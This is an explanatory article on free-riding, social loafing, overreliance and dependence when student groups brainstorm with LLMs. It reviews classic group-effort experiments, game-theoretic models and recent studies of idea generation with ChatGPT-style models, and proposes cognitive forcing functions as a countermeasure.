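# Overreliance and Free-Riding When Student Groups Use LLMs, and Cognitive Forcing Functions as a Countermeasure

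## What free-riding, overreliance and cognitive forcing mean

Overreliance and free-riding are separate problems that can arise when student groups use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or worse than what one would have produced alone. Free-riding means contributing little because one shares in the group's result anyway. A cognitive forcing function is a step added to a task at the moment of decision to counter overreliance. It interrupts quick acceptance and requires analytical thinking. Psychologists were measuring reduced effort in groups long before LLMs existed, and cognitive forcing began as advice to doctors.

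### Four students and one chatbot

Suppose a lecturer gives four students, Ines, Tom, Farah and Jonas, half an hour to list ways of cutting food waste in the university canteen. They hand in one list and all get the same mark. They have a chatbot open on a laptop.

Tom is free-riding. He contributes nothing because the list will be filled without him and he will get the mark anyway. He could also do this without the chatbot, by relying on the other three group members.

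Jonas does talk, but less than he could. Alone he would find twelve ideas in half an hour, and at the table he finds five. He has made no calculation about the mark; he has just fallen in with the pace of the others. If the missing seven are ideas he didn't bother to look for, this is social loafing: the measured drop in a person's effort when working in a group compared with working alone, whatever the motive. (The brainstorming experiments below give another reason why they might be missing.)

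Free-riding usually shows up in measurements as social loafing, which is a drop in effort when someone works in a group rather than alone. A chatbot can hide that drop. A student who free-rides in a group may also paste in the chatbot's answer when given the same task and laptop alone. Their effort is then equally low in both settings, so the comparison shows no drop even though they are free-riding in the group.

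Ines works harder than anyone. She writes down fifteen ideas of her own, then adds a suggestion from the chatbot to leave unsold hot dishes on the counter overnight and sell them at half price the next day. She doesn't notice that this is unsafe. She has overrelied on the chatbot, although she left no work to others and its suggestion replaced none of her own ideas.

Farah takes ten suggestions from the chatbot, checks each against what she knows of the canteen, rejects two bad ones and hands in the eight good ones. She judged the output well, so she isn't overrelying on the chatbot, but none of the ideas are her own. This is dependence, which means a learner uses LLM contributions in place of their own, whether or not the output is good.

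The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can fail to fix another. A compulsory pause before copying from the chatbot might have prevented Ines's mistake, but it wouldn't affect Tom, who copies nothing. A separate mark for each student would give Tom a reason to contribute, but the quickest way to do so would be to paste in the chatbot's ideas as his own.

### Loafing before LLMs

Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published the first well-known measurements of group performance in 1913. He had men pull on a rope as hard as they could, alone or together, while a gauge recorded the force. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one man averaged 63 kg, three together 160 kg, and eight together 248 kg. Eight men each pulling 63 kg would have reached 504 kg, so the group produced 49% of its potential force.

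That alone doesn't prove that anyone tried less hard, because people on a rope also pull at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, ruled out coordination problems by blindfolding people and having them pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. People pulled at 90% of their solo force when they thought they had one partner, and at 85% when they thought they had two or more. In real groups, too, most of the drop came with the second and third member, and a fourth, fifth or sixth made little further difference. If the same pattern holds for coursework, cutting a project group from five students to three would do little to reduce loafing.

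Latane and colleagues ran the same kind of test with shouting, and gave social loafing its name. They blindfolded six male undergraduates at a time and played a recording of a shouting crowd through headphones, so that nobody could hear himself or the others. Real groups of six produced 36% of their potential noise. Students who shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them reached 74% of their solo volume. Latane and colleagues attribute about half of the overall loss to loafing and half to poor coordination, but in groups of six, reduced effort accounts for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost.

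One explanation Latane and colleagues offer for why people work less hard in groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson's account of the free rider. If *n* people share a reward equally and nobody can tell who did what, each person gets back only 1/*n* of whatever their own effort adds, so the incentive to work shrinks in the same proportion. A shared mark works in much the same way. If an extra hour of work would raise a student's mark by four points on a solo assignment, the same hour would raise it by only one point in a group of four where the mark reflects the average contribution. By this reasoning, loafing should stop once somebody can identify each person's input and reward it.

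Other motives produce the same drop in effort. Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, list two besides free-riding. People feel less responsible when more people share the responsibility, and they match their effort to what they see others doing, as Jonas did. Much of this account rests on a 1993 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, which defines loafing as a reduction in both motivation and effort. Karau and Williams connect loafing with feeling that one's contribution is unnecessary, and expect less of it when people believe someone is measuring their individual performance. They also complained that each existing theory explained only one mechanism. That is a good reason to use "social loafing" for the measured drop and "free-riding" for one possible motive behind it.

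### Why brainstorming groups lose ideas

Even in brainstorming, which looks like the group task least likely to suffer, groups usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with "nominal" groups, in which four people worked alone and the researchers pooled their lists and removed duplicates. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found a loss in quality as well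 as quantity. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them down.

There were three possible reasons why groups lost ideas. Members might free-ride because the experimenter pools everyone's ideas. They might hold ideas back for fear of judgment, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension. Or they might lose ideas while waiting their turn to speak, which is called production blocking. Only free-riders are unwilling to contribute. Students who are afraid or blocked may be trying hard, but from across the classroom they look the same as free-riders.

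Diehl and Stroebe tested possible causes of real groups' lower output one at a time. To isolate free-riding, they told some of 48 schoolboys that they would compare each boy's own output with someone else's, and told the others that they would assess only pooled output. Expecting individual assessment raised the output of real groups of four from 24 ideas to 32, and that of nominal groups, whose members worked apart, from 65 to 84. But real groups with individual assessment still produced only about half as many ideas as nominal groups without it. Whether the boys worked together or apart accounted for 83% of the variation in output, and the assessment instructions for 8%.

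Fear of judgment also reduced output. Students working alone on how to improve life in the suburbs averaged 63 ideas, while those who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror averaged 31. If this fear explained why groups did worse, adding more of it should hurt people working alone more than people already sitting among their peers. Diehl and Stroebe could not show that it did, though their test was weak, with two groups per condition. In the same experiment, the threat of evaluation cut the output of nominal groups from 102 ideas to 66 when students expected to be assessed individually, but only from 82 to 78 when they expected to be assessed collectively. Making each student's contribution visible for marking may therefore discourage free-riding but also frighten some students into silence.

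In the last experiment, on blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member was talking, and told some students to speak only when no other light was on.

| Condition (four students each) | Had to wait their turn | Could hear the others | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | yes | yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | yes | yes | 38 |
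| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | yes | no | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | no | no | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | no | no | 106 |

Waiting to speak roughly halved the output, and hearing the others made no significant difference. The groups weren't short of time, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that short-term memory holds only a few ideas, so a person holding one ready to say cannot develop the next. Brainwriting, in which members write ideas separately before sharing them, removes the wait. With only three groups per condition, the exact averages mean little, but the gap is very wide. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, still names this waiting, known as blocking, as the major cause of lost output.

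So Jonas may have lost his seven ideas while Ines was talking, and may not be loafing. Finding that students offer fewer ideas around a table does not by itself show that they are trying less, whether or not a chatbot is present.

The small role of free-riding in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments does not show that it is minor in student work generally. They attributed it to how little effort contributing took, since participants only had to call out suggestions and had to stay for the full fifteen minutes whatever they did. A project report takes evenings and weekends. Free-riding can occur even when a task takes little effort, as Harkins and Petty showed in 1982. They had people write uses for an object on cards and drop them anonymously into a common box. People who believed that everyone had the same object wrote fewer ideas than those who believed that each member had a different one.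 The cards were untraceable in both cases, and the difference was whether people's own ideas seemed dispensable.

### Fast and analytical thinking

Overreliance differs psychologically from free-riding. It concerns what a student does with an answer already on the screen, and it can happen to someone working alone.

Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower, analytical thinking. Intuitive thinking is automatic, and Bang and Frith (2017) write in *Making better decisions in groups* that most of it happens too quickly to reach awareness. In analytical thinking, a person deliberately stops, looks for alternatives and checks the first answer against them. This adds to cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Bang and Frith also write that once people have found a solution that seems satisfying, they tend to spend their effort justifying it instead of looking for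 a better one. A chatbot can supply such a solution before the search has begun, as when Ines thought half-price leftovers sounded sensible and moved on.

Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt at that point. The idea comes from emergency medicine, where *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) described how to train doctors to catch their own diagnostic errors. Checklists of alternative diagnoses and planned time-outs in the operating room serve a similar purpose. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, place cognitive forcing within a wider family of forcing functions. At one extreme, a hospital removes concentrated potassium from its wards, which prevents a fatal mistake whatever the staff are thinking. A *cognitive* forcing function works only if the clinician consciously stops and considers an alternative. Similarly, in the classroom,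 locking the laptop for ten minutes prevents copying during that time but doesn't guarantee that anybody thinks.

In medicine, Croskerry and colleagues call debiasing "an inexact science", and the test of forcing strategies they cite found minor effects. Some medical education researchers also doubt the premise that most diagnostic errors begin in fast thinking. The experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) had more encouraging results with AI advice, finding that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did. The benefit was larger for people high in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Research that Stieglitz and colleagues review links a low need for cognition to social loafing, so forcing functions may be least helpful to the students most inclined to loaf in a group.

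### Why dependence matters more for a learner

At work, people often use software specifically to hand off tasks. Stieglitz and colleagues describe virtual assistants that take over repetitive duties so that employees can concentrate on their main responsibilities. An employer who gets a better report sooner has little reason to care whether a person or software drafted it, as long as somebody on the team can still tell when the draft is wrong.

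The lecturer asked for a list of ways to cut canteen waste so that four students would practise coming up with ideas, not because the lecturer has a use for the list. Suppose that Farah's eight ideas from the chatbot are better than the five she would have found herself. The list improves and the mark goes up, but Farah has practised choosing between ideas rather than coming up with them. That missed practice would not show in the mark, only in an unaided test, which is a later test of the same skill or knowledge taken without the LLM.

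A marker can spot overreliance in a group's work when it contains a mistake, such as hot dishes left out overnight, but can't see dependence on good output. As LLMs make fewer mistakes, students will have fewer bad answers to accept and more reason to use the good ones in place of their own.

Some dependence on an LLM does a learner no harm. If the chatbot had only tidied the list's formatting, no student would have missed any practice that the lecturer cared about. Dependence becomes harmful when the LLM does the part of the task that the exercise is meant to train, and a reader can't tell from a shared product which students missed that practice. Ines and Tom got the same mark, although she had practised for half an hour and he hadn't practised at all.

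## Why group members do less when an LLM can contribute

A chatbot gives all four students at the canteen table a reason to do less, because their list will fill up even if none of them thinks. Members may free-ride because their own effort seems unnecessary, because nobody can tell who contributed what, or because they see others coasting. They may overrely on the chatbot because they stop looking for alternatives once they have a finished answer. Feeling less responsible for the result could lead to both problems, since members may then write less and check less.

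### Effort that seems unnecessary

A member's effort is dispensable when the group seems likely to succeed without it. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, gave undergraduates some tasks in which the best member's performance decided the group's score, and others in which the worst member's did. Weaker members have the most reason to ease off in the first kind of task, and stronger members in the second. As expected, ability affected effort in opposite ways in the two kinds of task. In a second experiment, effort fell as groups grew. The experimenters could identify every member's performance throughout, so this kind of free-riding can persist when everyone's contribution is visible.

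A group that needs one good idea depends on its best member, and an LLM can easily take that member's place. But if Jonas's job is to count the plates of food that the canteen throws away, the group still needs him, because an LLM can't do that. In *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks*, Larson, Bihary and Egan found that people put more effort into a tiring physical task when it was a critical part of a two-person team's work than when they did it alone.

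Some evidence suggests that students who use AI see their own effort as dispensable. *Validating the AIM–N*, which tests a questionnaire on motivation and AI in higher education, found in a survey that heavier users more often felt their academic tasks were pointless, though they valued learning no less than others did. The survey can't show which came first, and students who already find an assignment pointless may be quicker to hand it to a chatbot.

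### A worked example

*Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) attributes low effort in groups to three causes: people see no value in contributing, see no link between their contribution and the result, or find contributing too burdensome. An LLM can weaken the link between contribution and result without changing how valuable or burdensome contributing is.

Suppose four students need one good idea between them. If the group succeeds, each student receives a payoff of 1. Each student who works has a 0.5 chance of finding a good idea, independently of the others, and working lowers that student's payoff by 0.03. A student who cares only about their own payoff will work if doing so raises the group's chance of success by more than 0.03.

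Without an LLM, the group fails only if every worker fails, so *k* workers succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^*k*. With an LLM that finds a good idea 80% of the time, the group fails only if the LLM fails too, so the probability of success rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5^*k*.

| Students working | Success without LLM | Added by the last student | Success with LLM | Added by the last student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
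| 0 | 0% | – | 80% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 97.5% | 0.025 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.0625 | 98.75% | 0.0125 |

Without the LLM, even the fourth student adds 0.0625 to the group's probability of success, which outweighs the effort of working, so all four work. With the LLM, a third student would add only 0.025, which does not outweigh the effort, so two work and two stop. The group's success rate rises from 93.75% to 95%. A lecturer who saw only the results would conclude that the LLM had helped and could not tell that half the group had stopped working.

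The two members who stop working each get 0.95, while the two who keep working each get 0.92, net of effort. If all four worked alongside the LLM, each would get 0.9575, more than even the two non-workers get now. This doesn't happen because a third worker would bear all of the extra effort but receive only a quarter of the benefit.

A better LLM can even make the group's result worse. With an LLM that succeeds 87% of the time, two students work and the group succeeds 96.75% of the time. At 89%, a second student's contribution no longer justifies the effort, so only one works and the group's success rate drops to 94.5%. Above 94%, nobody works. The group's success rate never falls below the 93.75% it achieved without the LLM, though, so comparing grades before and after the LLM arrived would not reveal the problem.

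All this assumes that students know the odds and that the LLM's failures are unrelated to theirs. If the LLM and the students tend to miss the same ideas, an extra student adds even less.

### A model in which the product gets worse

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, set out a more general model, in which the shared product can suffer too. The players are a manager and a number of workers. The manager picks the team and uses generative AI in place of anyone left out. Each worker *i* then makes two choices: how much effort to exert, *e*ᵢ, anywhere from 0 to 1, and whether to use AI, *g*ᵢ, which is either 0 or 1. Effort has a cost, *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), that rises with effort, and AI is free. The two choices determine the worker's contribution, *s*ᵢ, and the contributions combine into a shared benefit, *F*. Each worker on the team receives a fixed share of it, θᵢ, so the payoff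 is

*U*ᵢ = θᵢ*F*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) − *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ).

The manager keeps whatever the workers don't receive.

Taitler and Ben-Porat isolate the effect of AI by comparing the same team in two situations, one in which nobody may use AI and one in which everybody does. In each, they look for an equilibrium, where no worker would gain by changing only their own effort. If there are several, they take the one that is best for all the workers.

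In the main example, two workers each receive 30% of a shared benefit equal to 8*s*₁*s*₂. AI doesn't help worker 1, but it lets worker 2 contribute about 0.45 with no effort. Without AI, worker 2 puts in 0.25 effort and contributes 0.5. With AI, worker 2 stops putting in effort, and the shared benefit falls from 4 to about 3.6. Worker 2's payoff still doubles, from 0.53 to 1.07, because the effort saved outweighs their share of the lost benefit. Worker 1 works as hard as before but receives less.

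Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that effort can fall from the maximum to zero even when AI improves a contribution by an arbitrarily small amount. Their proof relies on very special conditions. Worker 1 loses nothing by working, so always makes the full effort. Worker 2 gains √*e*₂ from working but loses exactly √*e*₂ to the effort, so the payoff is zero at every level of effort. The rule for choosing between equilibria breaks this tie in favour of full effort, since that is best for worker 1. AI then adds a tiny amount, ε, inside the square root of the gain. Worker 2's payoff becomes √(*e*₂ + ε) − √*e*₂, which is highest at zero effort. If ε is 0.0001, the shared benefit falls from 4 to 0.04.

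But worker 2 was already indifferent between working and not working. If effort cost a tenth less, worker 2 would make the full effort with or without an AI this weak. The proof shows that a negligible AI can lead an indifferent worker to do nothing, but it gives no reason to expect this in an ordinary student group. The main example is better grounds for concern because it doesn't depend on indifference.

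The model also differs from a brainstorming group in how contributions combine. In the model, they either add up or multiply each other, as when software needs both a working interface and a working database. One worker's effort therefore never makes another's less valuable, so nobody does less because a teammate is working hard. In the four-student example, however, one good idea makes the next unnecessary. Taitler and Ben-Porat leave such substitutable contributions to future work. They also assume that using AI never makes a contribution worse, so nobody in the model can overrely on it.

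For education, the model's largest omission is the private value of learning. It treats effort only as a burden, offset by a share of the product, but a student who works also gets practice that nobody else shares. Suppose that practice is worth 0.02 to each student who works in the four-student example. The fourth student then gains 0.0325 from working, more than the 0.03 subtracted for effort, and the whole group goes back to work. This only happens if students consider the practice when they decide whether to work, and its benefit may not appear until an unaided test months later, while the effort is immediate.

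### Responsibility shared with a chatbot

People may also work less because they feel that someone else is partly responsible for the result. A 2021 online experiment by Stieglitz and colleagues provided early evidence on whether people feel this way about a machine. The 102 participants, most of them students, imagined choosing small cars for a company's fleet. They read test reports on five cars, rated each one, and could ask a chatbot called ConsultantBot for its verdict. The chatbot matched keywords to prewritten answers rather than using an LLM, and its verdicts came from a real person who was sometimes wrong. Participants sent it about six queries per car, then filled in questionnaires about their effort, their personality and who had been responsible for the outcome.

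People who said they generally loafed in teams also reported more loafing with the bot. The correlation was 0.344, so general loafing accounted for about 12% of the variation. Reported loafing with the bot was much more strongly correlated, at 0.710, with how responsible people held the bot for the result. People with a higher need for cognition reported less loafing in teams generally, but need for cognition had no significant link to loafing with the bot.

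The experiment doesn't show that the bot reduced anyone's effort, because nobody did the task alone or with a human partner for comparison. Some of the questions meant to detect loafing asked whether the bot had made the task quicker or easier, and a participant who worked hard could truthfully say yes. The task also asked participants to make judgments rather than come up with ideas. Stieglitz and colleagues had first tried a brainstorming task with ten people, but four ignored the bot and three others consulted it only after writing down their own ideas.

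Stieglitz and colleagues call it "smart loafing" when employees save effort this way for more useful work, but they warn that it may not be smart in a learning environment.

More recent evidence complicates the idea that people shift responsibility onto machines. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating between loan applicants, with no clear culprit. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. This held even when participants imagined being that human.

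These mistakes were imagined, and the blame people accept after a mistake may not reflect the effort they made beforehand. A student might do little because a chatbot is there and still accept the blame when its suggestion goes wrong. Even so, the two sets of findings together make spread responsibility one of the less certain explanations for why people do less with an LLM.

### Contributions that nobody can tell apart

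The older experiments on loafing suggested that groups could reduce it by identifying who had produced what. That is no longer enough when the group has an LLM, because a student can read out a chatbot's idea as his own and the others will credit him with it, unable to see that he didn't think of it.

Careful work also becomes harder to see. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, point out that colleagues can observe someone using AI but usually can't see them write the prompts, check the output or correct it. Farah's eight checked suggestions look just like eight that Tom might have pasted without reading. If she gets no credit for checking, she has less reason to do it next time and could start to over-rely on the chatbot.

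### Not wanting to be the sucker

Free-riding can spread from one member to another. A student who notices that others are coasting may cut back to avoid doing their work for them, which psychologists call the sucker effect. Kerr (1983), in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*, demonstrated it with a task in which people pumped air to reach a set target. As Shepperd describes the experiment, people with a capable, hard-working partner pumped less than people who worked alone, which is ordinary free-riding. People whose capable partner slacked also pumped less than those who worked alone.

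People in the last group worked for themselves, next to someone capable who was making little effort, and pumped as hard as people on their own. Seeing someone slack reduced participants' effort only when that person stood to benefit from their work, which shows that they weren't just copying a bad example. *The Protestant Work Ethic and Group Performance* (2005) adds evidence that free-riding and the sucker effect have different motives. Belief in work as a value influenced free-riding, while approval of fair exchange influenced the sucker effect.

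In the example of the four students with an 80% LLM, the two who still work should carry on, on the arithmetic alone, because each would lose 0.05 by quitting and save only 0.03. But if both quit because they resent the idle pair, and nobody replaces them, only the LLM is left and the group succeeds 80% of the time, down from 93.75% before it had the LLM.

*Making teamwork work* (Francis, Pritchard and colleagues, 2024), a review of teamwork in universities, warns that engaged students may withdraw to avoid doing everything. But it also cites a study at a Chinese university in which students did more to make up for teammates who contributed little. That result may differ from Kerr's because his slacking partners were visibly capable. People may help a teammate who can't contribute but resent one who could and doesn't. A chatbot makes it harder to believe that a silent teammate can't contribute,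 so it may make resentment more likely.

Using the chatbot can also cause resentment. Wu and Jiao surveyed 375 employees and found that those who saw a colleague working more with AI gave that colleague less help. Seeing the colleague as lazy or as avoiding responsibility partly explained the link, and a scenario experiment also tested how AI use affected those judgments and people's willingness to help. The study looked at employees helping colleagues, not students doing their own share of the work. But the same suspicion in a project group could lead Ines to do less because of Farah, even though Farah had checked every suggestion.

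### When a finished answer ends the search

None of these motives explains Ines's mistake with the leftovers, since she wasn't trying to save effort or get back at anyone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, notes that people often treat an AI's suggestions as strong guidelines and don't look for more information. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. If the AI's answer happens to be good, ending the search there leads to dependence instead of overreliance.

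An experiment with a robot suggests that people can stop thinking while still appearing to search. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others received pictures in which they believed a robot had already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, and then the robot missed five defects.

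Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups spent about the same time and uncovered about the same area, and both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

Cymek and colleagues present their finding as possible social loafing, but it could equally be overreliance. Only the robot group saw marks on the pictures, and those marks might have dulled attention just as much if the students had believed they came from simple software rather than a teammate.

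### Is the LLM a teammate or a tool?

Group members may do less when an LLM contributes because they treat it as a teammate, or simply because it has done part of the work. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to compare an LLM with a human partner who contributes the same thing.

The few direct comparisons give little sign that people loaf with a machine as they do with a human teammate. In a 2020 experiment that Cymek and colleagues summarise, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They filled as many bags, and just as accurately, in a team as alone. Those with the robot tended to report making the least effort, but their output was no lower.

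Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, directly compared the labels "human" and "AI". They grouped three people with a computer program and told the people that this fourth member was either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally, so each token a player put in returned only 0.375 tokens to that player. Each player therefore earned more by keeping tokens, even though the group earned more when everyone contributed.

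Across 236 participants, the label made no significant difference, and a further test ruled out an effect of more than five tokens. Whether the program contributed everything or nothing also made no significant difference. However, participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't single out the program as a free-rider and resent it. They were also giving up tokens rather than effort, and the program never did their thinking for them. The experiment shows that calling a member an AI needn't weaken cooperation, but it didn't test what happens when an AI fills the group's list of ideas.

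The way an AI agent appears on screen may affect how much group members loaf. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people held discussions with a generative AI agent under three interface layouts. Participants with stronger preferences reported less loafing in the "Roundtable" layout than in the other two, while their partners reported no difference. The evidence is weak because the loafing was self-reported and the difference appeared in only one of the two roles.

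Participants in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, and there is a good case for that view. Using a dishwasher also reduces a person's effort, but it isn't considered social loafing. An LLM gets no mark, doesn't tire and can't feel exploited, so leaving work to it is unfair only if another student has to make up the difference.

But an LLM can increase free-riding among group members without being a teammate itself. In the four-student example, a book that contained a good idea 80% of the time would have the same effect as the LLM. Two students would stop working and rely partly on the other two. If that is the main mechanism, making a chatbot seem less human won't get the idle students working again. They need a part of the task that the chatbot can't do for them, or a reason to value the practice.

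## Who supplies the ideas in brainstorming with an LLM

People who brainstorm with an LLM can finish with more ideas, and more varied ones, than people who work without it, while writing fewer ideas themselves. They may write fewer because they are loafing, because reading the LLM's suggestions takes time, or because the LLM has already listed the obvious ideas. Most experiments can't separate these causes.

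In an early study, *Towards Human-AI-Collaboration in Brainstorming*, Memmert and Tavanapour (2023) had 24 people each brainstorm with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and examined how they worked and what they thought of it. The model's suggestions could prompt people to think of further ideas, an effect known as cognitive stimulation, but the researchers also saw a risk of free-riding. Because each session had only one person, no teammate had to make up for any missing effort, so the risk was closer to dependence on the model.

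### Leaning on ChatGPT more than on classmates

Filatova and Victorino (2026), in *Enhancing Creativity and Collaboration in Data Science*, studied real groups. They recruited 40 students who were taking or had taken data science courses, ten for each of four conditions. Participants brainstormed either in groups of five or alone, with or without ChatGPT. They had up to ten minutes to suggest how universities could help society become more sustainable. In a pilot session, six students had ChatGPT open on a laptop but hardly used it, so the researchers made its use compulsory after the first five minutes.

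Students' satisfaction with the session differed significantly among the four conditions and tended to be highest in the two with ChatGPT, but their satisfaction with the resulting ideas did not differ significantly. Before and after the session, students also rated their agreement with three statements about their own creativity. In the ChatGPT groups, agreement rose only for the statement about being able to generate many ideas. Some of that increase may come from how students read the statement, because they may have counted ChatGPT's ideas as their own.

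To measure free-riding, Filatova and Victorino asked the ten students in the ChatGPT groups to rate two statements from 1 to 7. The first was about feeling less inclined to engage and more prone to rely on other participants' efforts. The second was worded the same way but referred to ChatGPT's input instead of other participants' efforts. The students agreed more strongly with the second, a difference that would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. Filatova and Victorino take this to confirm that people free-ride more when they brainstorm with AI than without it.

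The design can't support that conclusion, which requires comparing the ChatGPT groups with the ordinary groups. The only question both kinds of group answered was about relying on other participants, and their answers did not differ significantly. If anything, students in the ordinary groups relied on each other slightly more. Some students may have relied on ChatGPT instead of a classmate, which could have left the total amount of free-riding unchanged.

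The ChatGPT statement is also hard to interpret. Students had to use ChatGPT, so agreeing that they relied on it partly means they followed the instructions. The wording combines low engagement with reliance, so a student who worked hard to improve ChatGPT's suggestions had no good answer. With only two ChatGPT groups, one disengaged group could have decided the result. Filatova and Victorino don't report how many ideas came from students and how many from ChatGPT, which would have been a more direct measure.

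One student's comment is more telling than the ratings. The student wrote that knowing ChatGPT was coming "made me reluctant to put effort and start thinking on my own". The comment describes the first half of the session, before the group had seen any of ChatGPT's suggestions, so neither reading time nor a lack of obvious ideas can explain the reluctance.

This is only one student, but the same set-up could test whether groups hold back when they expect help from ChatGPT. For the first five minutes, the ordinary groups and the ChatGPT groups do the same task and differ only in what they expect to happen next. If the ChatGPT groups write fewer ideas in that time, it is because they expect help.

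### When the list grows and a person's share shrinks

Memmert, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, counted ideas by source. They gave 75 people, nearly all of them informatics students, ten minutes to answer "How can we reduce food waste?" in a purpose-built app. Everyone worked without human partners. For about half, the app had a button that called up three suggestions at a time from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. This group had to press the button at least once and could copy any of the suggestions into their own lists. Afterwards, all participants chose their four best ideas.

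Memmert and colleagues used four common measures of brainstorming. Fluency is the number of ideas. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, so ten ideas about composting would score lower than three ideas, one each about composting, portion sizes and food banks. Novelty is how original or surprising an idea is, and value is how useful it is. Five judges, who didn't know which participants had used GPT-3.5, rated the novelty and value of the chosen ideas from 1 to 7.

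For people who worked with GPT-3.5, Memmert and colleagues calculated each measure twice, once for the ideas the person wrote and once for the whole list.

| Measure | Without GPT-3.5 | With GPT-3.5, own ideas only | With GPT-3.5, all ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (median number of ideas) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Flexibility (median number of categories) | 3 | no significant difference | 5 |
| Novelty (mean rating) | 2.9 | no significant difference | 3.4 |
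| Value (median rating) | 4.4 | no significant difference | 4.9 |

The joint lists scored higher than the unaided ones on all four measures. But people with GPT-3.5 wrote fewer ideas themselves, four instead of five, and their own ideas were not significantly more varied, novel or useful. Memmert and colleagues advise caution about the drop because, although statistically significant, it is smaller than an experiment of this size can reliably detect.

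A joint score can easily hide a decline like this. Suppose Ines, who wrote fifteen ideas of her own about the canteen, writes only ten next time and copies eight from the chatbot. Her list grows from fifteen ideas to eighteen, while her own contribution falls by a third. The total rises whenever the copied ideas outnumber the ones the person no longer writes, which happens quickly when each click gives three suggestions.

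Quality ratings can rise in the same way. Among the ideas participants chose as their best, the median novelty rating was 2.8 for those written by people and 4.0 for those from GPT-3.5. Someone with four ideas rated 2.8 who replaces one with a GPT-3.5 idea rated 4.0 raises their average to 3.1 without thinking of a better idea themselves.

The joint score also doesn't show that the person and the model did better together than the model would have done alone, because Memmert and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 by itself. Judges rated the GPT-3.5 ideas that people selected above people's own ideas on both novelty and value, but its unsorted suggestions might have scored lower. Newer models generate better ideas than GPT-3.5, which could raise the joint score further even if people put in no more effort.

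An experiment on writing suggests that work shared with an LLM is also a weaker indicator of the person's ability. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things just by thinking. Participants worked alone, and 212 had access to ChatGPT. Four outside raters scored the creativity of each text from 1 to 10.

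Access to ChatGPT raised scores by about 0.3 points, but people who had access and didn't use it gained nothing. Participants also took a test of divergent thinking, in which they named words as unrelated to each other as possible. Their results were related to how creative the raters found their texts, but only for texts written without ChatGPT. A lecturer marking the assisted texts would therefore learn less about how inventive each writer was.

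### Three people and one shared chatbot

*Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, by Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), counts the ideas that group members came up with themselves. In the experiment, 24 people from a Japanese university worked in groups of three, typing ideas into a shared chat channel for 15 minutes on practical topics such as how a café could increase its sales. In some rounds, members could ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for three ideas at a time, and the whole group saw each request and answer.

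Groups wrote an average of 17.4 ideas without the model and 8.1 of their own with it. The quality of people's ideas did not differ significantly. In the round with the model, people supplied an average of 40% of all the ideas in the channel, which implies a total of roughly twenty. A teacher who counted every idea on the screen would therefore see a small increase, even though people's own output had more than halved.

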